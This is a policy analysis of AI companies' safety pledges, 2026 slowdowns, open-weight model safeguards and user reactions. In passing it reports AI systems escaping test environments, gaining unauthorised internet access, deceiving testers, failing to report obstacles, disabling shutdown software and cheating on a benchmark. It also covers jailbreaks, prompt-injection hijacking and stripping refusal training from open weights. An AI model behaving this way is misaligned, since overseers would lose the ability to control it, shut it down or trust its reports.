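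These statements are the strongest evidence so far that competition has led a company to loosen a commitment, though they don't identify a particular rival. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up the promise because of what competitors might do, before any had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

Anthropic had other reasons too. It had found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and it now prefers to require an argument that a model is safe. Similar difficulties had led to earlier revisions. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had left teams too little time to improve their methods. Anthropic might have made some of these changes even without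 competitors.

The old promise was also less firm than many readers assumed. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Even so, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many outsiders believed the company had broken its word, and raises the question of why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. If other companies reason this way, a strict company that retreats could do more damage than a permissive one, because many people had expected Anthropic to set an example on pausing and few had expected that of xAI.

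### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's promise was flexible from the start. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said it would pause development or deployment if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, but it allowed itself to take other measures instead, such as more precise tests. The February 2025 revision added the condition about other developers. Google DeepMind argued that some protections have little social value unless every developer of similar systems adopts them. Protecting one company's model from theft does little good, for example, if a thief can steal an equally dangerous one from a competitor.

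Meta's February 2025 promise to stop development covered only a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe and whose risk Meta could not reduce. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique. The promise therefore depended partly on what competitors released, although it had no separate clause about them. Meta has since added provisions on losing control of AI systems.

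In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that its reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. It added that some companies had cited conditions that depend on competitors. The reviewers thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The judgement fits Anthropic best, because it removed a general commitment to pause and said so. "Weakened" is fairer than "voided" for OpenAI, which kept an instruction to halt at the Critical level but added a way to relax its safeguards. Google DeepMind and Meta had less to withdraw because their earlier promises already gave them considerable discretion. The reviewers' evidence ended in early June, so it doesn't cover the later slowdowns at two of the four companies.

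### Would a lone pause help?

Companies defend these changes by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that one company could slow down without help from regulators.

Suppose three companies are developing dangerous AI and each adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 6%. If company A pauses alone and the risk from the other two stays the same, the total falls to about 4%, so the pause is worthwhile even though the others carry on.

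The defence works only if A's presence makes the others safer. Perhaps B and C copy A's precautions and would each add 3.5 points of risk without them. If A stopped and its influence disappeared, the total risk would rise to 7%, so A would do more good by continuing.

Company A may be right about this, but B and C can honestly make the same argument about themselves, and it can be sound for each company. All three then continue to race and the risk stays at 6%, although a joint pause would remove it for as long as the pause lasted.

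The argument is also convenient for a company, because it supports continuing to build a profitable product. Each company has to judge how careful it is compared with its rivals, and outsiders can seldom check that judgment. Anthropic's claim to be the more careful developer has better support than most, given its grades in the index, but those grades don't show that its rivals would become less careful if it paused.

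Amodei's own account of Anthropic's influence weakens the case for staying in front. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his theory of a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push others to adopt them. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

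Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but objects that when Anthropic develops more powerful AI to influence the industry, it also pushes its rivals to do the same. He adds that Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could lose its lead by pausing and still keep its influence, though recruits and rivals would probably be less interested in the example of a company several years behind.

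The defence is therefore stronger against a long pause by one company than against a short one. It is also a reason to seek a joint pause. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (30 July 2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

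Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a pause earlier in the year, but according to the Future of Life Institute, their calls depended on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together on identical and verifiable terms. No company promised to go first, and none said exactly what would start or end a pause.

### OpenAI slows down and withholds a model

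OpenAI was nevertheless the first of these companies to slow down on its own. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Heath (2026) reported the same day in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

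On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The promise to halt development at this level now applied for the first time. But the halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, which it described in the same post. By 11 September, it had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra.

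The episode shows the value and limits of such a promise. OpenAI had a public threshold, announced that a model had crossed it, and strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI also ran the tests, set the standard for the safeguards, and decided when it had done enough, and nobody outside the company could keep the model off the market.

Later in September, OpenAI either slowed down again or had still not fully resumed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model bypassed security measures and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI said it had paused both training and evaluation of these models.

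On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, added that the model had shown more deception in tests and more trouble staying within its permitted tasks.

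This is good evidence of restraint, because customers pay for persistence. A programmer who leaves an AI agent to fix a fault overnight wants it to keep trying, but not to use a colleague's password when it gets stuck. If AI companies were simply racing to the bottom, OpenAI would have released the model and promised to fix the problem later.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, however. The Hugging Face incident had embarrassed it, and the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, an article for Android Authority, Siddiqui (2026) reported that demand for Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Because it was already turning customers away, OpenAI may have had less to lose than usual by postponing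 its next model.

OpenAI soon released a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), it reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

### Anthropic delays its next model

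Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks from November. Amodei said he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects. The delay did not affect any Claude model already on sale.

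Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese report on that day's announcements, adds that Anthropic will postpone training further if it has not met its safety standards by January. The company had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, a figure that probably reflects both a thorough search and weak security.

In his essay, Amodei said Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant as a small first step towards limiting how fast AI systems can build their own successors.

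The hold on general release is the closest of these steps to content safeguards, because misuse filters block dangerous requests and answers. A company that expected to lose customers to less restricted rivals would have a reason to release the models anyway. But the filters concern serious misuse, so the hold doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to competition over content such as erotica.

Anthropic's written policy, in which it promised less than it had in 2023, does not appear to have required any of this. Neither of its two commitments to delay obviously applied, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. But since April the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and it now states that the company would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

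Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

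Both assessments can be right. A six-week delay may be a large part of one company's lead and still barely change when the world gets a dangerous capability, particularly because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. The forecasters' estimate comes from a model of AI progress and covers only the training delay, not the benefits of the extra security and alignment work. If that work prevents the theft of a powerful model, the estimate of two or three days would greatly understate its value.

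The small estimate also supports part of the companies' defence, that a short pause by one developer does little to slow the industry. But the delay seems to do Anthropic little harm too, since the company expects to start training in January and is still selling its existing models. The delay therefore gives little support to the idea that stopping for a few weeks would be too damaging for a careful company.

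### Did rivals match these steps?

OpenAI responded to the same concerns on the same day but did not copy Anthropic's delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would change as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check.

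OpenAI slowed down months before Anthropic announced its delay, so the timing doesn't suggest that it was following Anthropic. Anthropic could have been following OpenAI, but Amodei gave his company's own standards as the reason. Both companies also had incidents, worried employees and the same public debate to respond to. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable delays by early December. Anthropic's announcement was only a few days old by then, so their lack of response to it is weak evidence, but they had had since August to respond to OpenAI.

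Altman had wanted more coordination. At a staff meeting in September, he discussed joining rival companies in a voluntary pause, according to Siddiqui. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. By October he was explaining to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it hard to get every leading developer to agree.

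Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company has less reason to stop if it can't tell whether its rival has stopped, as in the earlier game between companies A and B.

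### What the Paris Call commits its signers to

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, offers little verification of this kind. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

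If one company's agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did, a prompt alert could help other developers by letting them check their own systems for the same weakness. The promise of outside testing is harder to hold companies to, because it applies only "where appropriate" and a company could decide that testing isn't appropriate.

The Call sets no common limit on risk, so signing it does not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to pause at any particular level of danger. Google and Meta did not sign, and the governments of China and the United States stayed out, so the Call also gives the two companies no assurance about what Google, Meta or developers in China will do. It therefore does not meet the conditions OpenAI and Anthropic had set for a joint pause.

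### How the pledges fare on the four-part test

The weakened pledges meet the second condition of the test because companies loosened their written commitments. They also come closer than any earlier case to meeting the third. Anthropic named competition as a reason for removing its pause promise, and OpenAI specified when a rival's conduct would allow it to lower its own safeguards. However, the OpenAI example shows only that the company prepared for such a response.

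The first condition is harder to meet. No company clearly gained from a weaker pause pledge, and Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Anthropic worried about competitors developing powerful AI quickly with weak protections, which is different from being permissive about content. xAI might fit both descriptions, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named it in the relevant passages.

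The fourth condition is only partly met, because other causes also contributed. Anthropic blamed weak regulation as well as competition, and both it and OpenAI had practical reasons to rewrite rules drafted before they had much experience with dangerous models. Still, competition was probably a major cause of Anthropic's change, because without rivals the company would have had little reason to make its promise depend on them.

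The pledges are therefore the best evidence so far of a race to the bottom, but the race is to weaken commitments, and the companies' conduct fits the theory less well. After loosening their promises, OpenAI withheld a model that customers might have liked, and Anthropic postponed one, a delay its competitors would have welcomed. Neither company waited for its rivals to do the same.

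## DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot as developers of open-weight models

DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot compete largely with models whose weights they publish. If one of them regrets a release, it can delete only its own copy, whereas OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because it had never let anyone else have a copy. An open-weight model can therefore behave very differently when other people run it than it does in its developer's own app.

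### What survives a download

| Safeguard | In the developer's own app | After a stranger downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer can close accounts | The developer has to find the user and enforce a licence |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | The stranger decides whether to run any |
| Training to refuse | Works unless a user talks the model round | A skilled user can remove it |
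| Leaving dangerous material out of training | The model never learned it | Still missing, unless someone trains the model on it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Copies stay in use |

Altering an open-weight model can almost completely undo its refusal training. In November 2026, an intruder on the servers of Prime Intellect, a company that runs open models for paying customers, replaced a copy of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash with one altered to remove refusals. Such a version was already public, so the intruder didn't have to make one. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* compares the two copies on three standard sets of harmful requests. Refusals fell from 98 of 100 to 1, from 304 of 313 to 2, and from 198 of 240 to none. The altered copy did as well as the original on two tests of capability.

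The intrusion lasted about 53 hours. During that time, a start-up whose homework helper relied only on this model's refusals could have been offering children a chatbot that refused almost nothing. A separate filter on the chatbot's answers would still have worked.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. But CAISI added that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. A jailbreak test of an open-weight model therefore mostly measures how well its safeguards work against people who use a copy hosted by someone else. These tests are still useful because most people use such copies.

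Open models are also catching up with closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute has put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. The institute said open models' growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Blocking a dangerous use of the best closed model may delay that use by only a few months, unless open-model developers hold something back too.

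### DeepSeek's record, model by model

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on it, and all 50 worked. The success rate was 96% on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, so the weakness was not limited to Chinese models. It was 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview.

CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, later tested R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, released that August. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the models lagged American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests under jailbreaking, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was also 12 times as likely as the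 American models to be hijacked when working as an agent, meaning that it followed instructions an attacker had hidden in something it read, such as an email.

CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from local weights, so the results leave out any filters in DeepSeek's own app. GPT-5 and Opus 4 can't be downloaded, and CAISI may have tested them with some of their makers' protections in place. That would exaggerate the gap, but probably not by enough to explain the difference between 94% and 8%. gpt-oss has open weights, so if it was in the jailbreak test, the result also suggests that a developer can make an open model much harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's were.

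CAISI works for a government that regards DeepSeek as a strategic rival, but others have reached similar results. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Low-skilled attackers got past its safeguards in 98 to 100% of attempts in every domain.

DeepSeek then paid for an outside evaluation that it could not edit, a practice the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found rare across the industry. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, covers an updated version of the model. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) summarises the result as progress on the previous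 version, with protections that were still fragile when testers tried to bypass them, particularly for hacking.

In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had described similarly mixed results. A Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, but the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. These failures matter more for controlling agents than for limiting what a chatbot will write.

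The newer V4.1-Flash refused 98 of 100 harmful requests when Prime Intellect tested the unaltered model. This result can't be compared with the jailbreak results, because a high refusal rate on such a test may only mean that the testers asked plainly. It does suggest that DeepSeek now trains its models to recognise most harmful requests, and that their safeguards are weaker when a user persists or alters the model.

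DeepSeek's safeguards were very weak at first but seem to have improved during 2026. Its F in the summer index is based on evidence up to early June, before the updated V4 Pro and the Concordia AI evaluation.

### Strict about politics, weak on misuse

DeepSeek's models reliably refuse to discuss some subjects because Chinese law requires it. The interim measures on generative AI that took effect in 2023 require companies serving the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that incites subversion or damages national unity. The measures also prohibit violent and obscene content. But a company risks its business in China if its chatbot mocks the Communist Party, and it faces no similar danger if someone abroad downloads the model and uses it to write phishing emails.

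CAISI's results fit these incentives. The DeepSeek models that readily complied with malicious requests also echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. In the Oversight Board's tests, DeepSeek's models refused far more requests to criticise governments that punish criticism than requests to criticise freer governments. Such a model could evade a historian's question about the Tiananmen Square massacre but still write a usable scam email for someone who copied a jailbreak from the internet.

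Open weights also let other developers loosen the political restrictions. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1 that answered questions on subjects the original avoided. China's rules cover services offered to the public in China, so a company elsewhere can lawfully do this. Open weights let a newspaper remove censorship and a criminal remove refusals about malware, and DeepSeek can't allow one without the other.

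### Mistral, last in the index and based in Europe

Mistral, the European Union's leading AI company, came last in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, although the EU has the most detailed AI law of any large market. The institute called this "European dissonance". It gave Mistral an F in five of the six domains and a D- for Information Sharing, and told the company to publish a safety framework and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. It also wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay "frontier risk", the danger from the most advanced models, and at times dismiss it.

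That is an advocacy group's description, but it fits what Mistral's chief executive told AFP about military customers, which was that deployment and use were not the company's business. For a developer of open-weight models this is partly true, since whoever runs the model has final control over its filters. It is less convincing about testing, because only the developer can examine a model before anyone else has it. If Mistral doesn't check whether a model would help someone plan an attack, a hospital that downloads it to summarise patient notes is unlikely to do so.

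Mistral's F is probably due partly to how little it disclosed, since it did not answer the institute's survey and can comply with the European code without publishing a framework. The AI Act also exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The benchmark results don't depend on disclosure, because they come from testing the models.

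Mistral has since released a much larger model. In October, The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company had made its new flagship available for download. The index's evidence is too old to cover the model. In tests by Amazon (2026), Large 4 solved 59.1% of the software engineering tasks in DeepSWE, well behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 77.9%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, it scored 30.1%, more than twice the score of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's closed flagship a generation earlier.

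Large 4 is therefore some way behind the strongest open models, so the lack of a published framework matters less for it than it would for Kimi. But OpenAI published a framework and tests of dangerous capabilities for models that were weaker at this kind of work, and which it could still have withdrawn if the tests had missed something.

### Moonshot and the missing hacking lessons

Moonshot faced this problem in October 2026. Government testers had found that its earlier model, Kimi K3, was better at hacking than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scoring 32% against 24%, but was well behind the leading American models. In 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Chrome, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best comparison models did so in 20 on average, TechInformed reported. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits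 or carry out attacks. Limited skill held K3 back on the hardest tasks, so an improved version would be more dangerous unless Moonshot took steps to prevent misuse.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot also trained a version with that material included, so the effect of removing it can be measured on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

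| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

On a test of 1,000 tasks, K3 would solve 333, the uncut version 905 and the released version 810. The new training would add 572 solved tasks, and the cuts would remove 95, about a sixth of that gain. The released version would fail twice as often as the uncut version, which Moonshot could have released, but would succeed almost two and a half times as often as K3, the model it replaces.

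Comparing K3.1 Pro with the uncut version is the right way to judge Moonshot's restraint, because the company chose not to publish the uncut version. Someone who runs a small company's servers cares more about what attackers can now download, so for them the useful comparison is with K3 and the best open rival. K3.1 Pro is a large advance on K3, but it scored slightly below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. On this test, its release therefore did not raise the highest score among open models, though releasing the uncut version would have.

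Moonshot's standard therefore depends partly on what DeepSeek releases. If a company promises only that its model won't be better at hacking than any already in circulation, it can release a more dangerous one each time a rival does. OpenAI's competitor clause has the same weakness.

Removing material from the training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. An altered copy of V4.1-Flash answers harmful questions because the original model had already learned the answers. A copy of K3.1 Pro with its refusals removed would still lack the material Moonshot cut. Somebody could teach it that material, but doing so takes data, expertise and enough hardware to train a model with nearly three trillion parameters. However, Moonshot cut very little. A model that is very good at programming can probably work out a lot about breaking programs, and Moonshot is selling K3.1 Pro on its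 programming ability, which brought it within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Moonshot presented the cuts as its own decision, though it had reasons to want a better reputation. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. In August K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also places the announcement amid growing fears about automated hacking. Moonshot may also have given up little, since few people who want help with a website need working exploits, although some security teams do.

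Moonshot's release is still evidence against a race to the bottom, because the company released a model that scored lower than it could have, even though DeepSeek, Moonshot's closest open-weight rival, had one that scored higher on the same test.

### Amazon's answer to the Chinese models

American companies have responded to the Chinese developers by releasing open models of their own. Amazon published Ergo, a model for coding and office tasks, on 1 December 2026. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, reports that Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division, saw a gap for a capable open-weight model from a trusted American organisation. Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, quotes him as saying that there "really isn't a competitive, viable U.S. based open weights model". Fried, however, lists Nvidia, Meta and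 several start-ups as other American suppliers.

Ergo scores 38 on an independent capability index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon is therefore relying on price, speed and its nationality to attract customers, and Wood said nothing to suggest that it wants to refuse fewer requests.

Amazon's published safeguards are mostly legal. The licence for its Ergo model includes an acceptable use policy that bans fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberately bypassing the model's safety measures (Cornelißen, 2026, *Amazon Ergo*). It also requires human oversight when customers use the model for consequential decisions about credit, medicine, jobs or law, and specifies that the model is not meant for people under 18. One day after the release, copies with the safety measures bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. Using these copies breaches its terms, but Amazon has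 to identify the users before it can enforce the licence.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* also sets out how the company identifies and manages severe risks, with thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and automated AI research. Amazon has tested an earlier model, Nova 2.0 Lite, against these thresholds. The benchmark table in Ergo's launch post compares the new model with a dozen others, but every row measures coding, science or professional work, so readers can't use it to judge Ergo on the framework's three risks.

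Cost limits misuse to some extent. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight of the most advanced data-centre chips, depending on the type. Gupta puts the price of a suitable server at $400,000 to $500,000. A teenager won't be able to run Ergo at home, but a criminal group can rent such a server by the hour. Hosting companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate contract to offer Ergo to others. This rule seems to have a commercial purpose, but Amazon could also use it to insist on filters.

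### What American companies have blamed on Chinese rivals

American companies have cited DeepSeek when arguing about regulation. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI pointed to DeepSeek as a sign that America's lead was narrow, and asked for relief from burdensome state laws so that Chinese companies would not benefit from them. OpenAI was arguing about who builds the most capable AI, and did not claim that customers were leaving because DeepSeek's chatbot refused fewer requests.

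The US government's complaints are also about capability. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and alleged that the company had access to Nvidia chips covered by US export rules.

Companies have given different reasons for loosening content rules. Altman cited freedom for adults, and Anthropic cited user feedback and regulation, among other things. Meta did name a competitor, xAI, when it announced in April 2025 that Llama 4 refused fewer political questions. It wrote that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about as rarely as Grok did, but that comparison does not explain why Meta made the change.

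DeepSeek would be a poor example of a rival that lowers content standards. By the time CAISI reported on its models, their use had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. But the models were cheap to use, free to download and stricter than most about politics, so this growth is weak evidence of demand for permissive chatbots.

The two kinds of competition can still affect each other through the law. If Congress overrides state AI laws to help American companies stay ahead of China, it may also remove state rules on what chatbots can say to children, depending on how it words the exemption. A company would then face weaker content rules because of a rival that does not compete with it on content.

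Open weights also give strict companies a new excuse to loosen their safeguards. A closed developer can argue that refusing a request achieves little when an altered copy of DeepSeek's model will answer it. This argument has some force for written erotica, which open models can produce well. It is weaker for hacking, where the best closed models are still months ahead. It is weakest for users such as a 14-year-old who has ChatGPT on a phone and doesn't know that open models exist.

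## How users and customers reacted to strict and permissive companies

A permissive company puts pressure on its rivals only if customers notice what it allows and some prefer it. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI companies by name, and app-tracking firms have estimated how many people installed or deleted chatbots after two controversies in early 2026. The first was Grok's image scandal in January. The second peaked in late February, when Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude without restrictions.

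Opinions and behaviour need separate treatment, because someone can tell a pollster that they distrust OpenAI and still use ChatGPT.

### What people say about AI companies

Many people don't know the companies well enough to compare their safeguards. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June which AI tools or models they had heard of. ChatGPT was familiar to 90% and Gemini to 83%, but Claude and Grok to only 51% each. Among adults under 30, 59% had heard of Claude and 58% had heard of Grok. Such figures can be too high, since some people tick any name that sounds plausible. Researchers at Caltech put a fictional company on the list in their own survey of registered voters.

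Recognising a company's name also doesn't mean knowing what it allows. In May 2026, four months after xAI's Grok had been in the news around the world, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked people whether they had "strong feelings, positive or negative" about any of six named companies, including xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

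People who know the companies rate them differently. Anthropic came 15th in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in America (Axios, 2026). Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, while the gap for Anthropic was one point (The Washington Times, 2026).

The Harris Poll's method gives little support for reading Anthropic's rank as a reward for strictness. The poll surveyed 18,523 Americans between 13 February and 3 March and asked them to rate companies they already knew on six aspects of reputation. Anthropic's score therefore leaves out the many people who had never heard of it. The government turned against Anthropic only on 27 February, so most of the answers probably came before the dispute reached its height. It was also Anthropic's first year in the poll, so there is no earlier score to compare.

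Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that net trust in xAI fell 5.5 points in a year, the largest fall among ten leading AI brands in the United States. Net trust is usually the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who don't. The image scandal is an obvious possible cause, but seven of the ten brands lost trust, and Musk gave people other reasons to change their minds about his companies. Gemini gained six points. Google is neither the strictest nor the most permissive of these companies on content, so Gemini's rise suggests that trust depends on much more than safeguards.

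Customer satisfaction varies less between AI companies than their reputations for safety would suggest. In April 2026 the American Customer Satisfaction Index gave Gemini 76 out of 100, Claude and ChatGPT 73 each, and Grok 71, according to CNET's *AI Trusted Less Than Social Media and Airlines*. But when YouGov (2026) asked Americans who had used generative AI in the past 30 days which tool they liked or preferred using most, 33.7% chose ChatGPT, 6.1% chose Claude, and a smaller share chose Grok.

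None of these pollsters asked whether a named company should restrict its chatbot more or less. Polls about AI in general don't answer that question either, because a person who dislikes AI because it may take their job could still be annoyed when a chatbot refuses to write something crude. Fortune (2026) reported that NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March and found that 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 13 to 16 February, 58% of Americans said they trusted AI little or not at all (YouGov, 2026).

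### Grok before and after January 2026

Grok was growing quickly before the scandal. Its share of the Americans who use a chatbot app on a given day rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026, according to Apptopia figures cited by Kantrowitz (2026). AIgazine reported that January 2026 was Grok's fourth straight month of growth, based on Similarweb's traffic estimates.

January was still unusually good. The later figures in the table come from Social Media Today's summary of a Wall Street Journal report based on AppMagic data, and from Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026).

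| Firm and measure | December 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb, monthly users | About 47 million | Just over 60 million | – | – |
| Similarweb, app downloads | About 11 million | About 16 million | – | – |
| AppMagic, app downloads | – | More than 20 million | – | About 8.3 million |
| Similarweb, daily users of the mobile app | – | – | 13.9 million | 12.2 million |
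| Similarweb, world rank among chatbot apps by daily users | – | 2nd | – | 5th |

The two firms' estimates of Grok's January downloads differ by at least four million, but they agree that the month was exceptional. Similarweb estimates 16 million. Grok would have had about 11 million of those if downloads had stayed at their December level, so the scandal, the new editing feature and the publicity could together explain at most about a third of the total. Their share is smaller if Grok would have kept growing without them.

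The gain did not last. AppMagic's estimate fell by almost 60% between January and April, and by then Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had overtaken Grok in daily use. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* is more positive, reporting that daily use worldwide rose 56% in the first quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter. But that quarter includes January, and Apptopia also found that Grok was losing users at a high rate, which suggests that many people tried the app and left.

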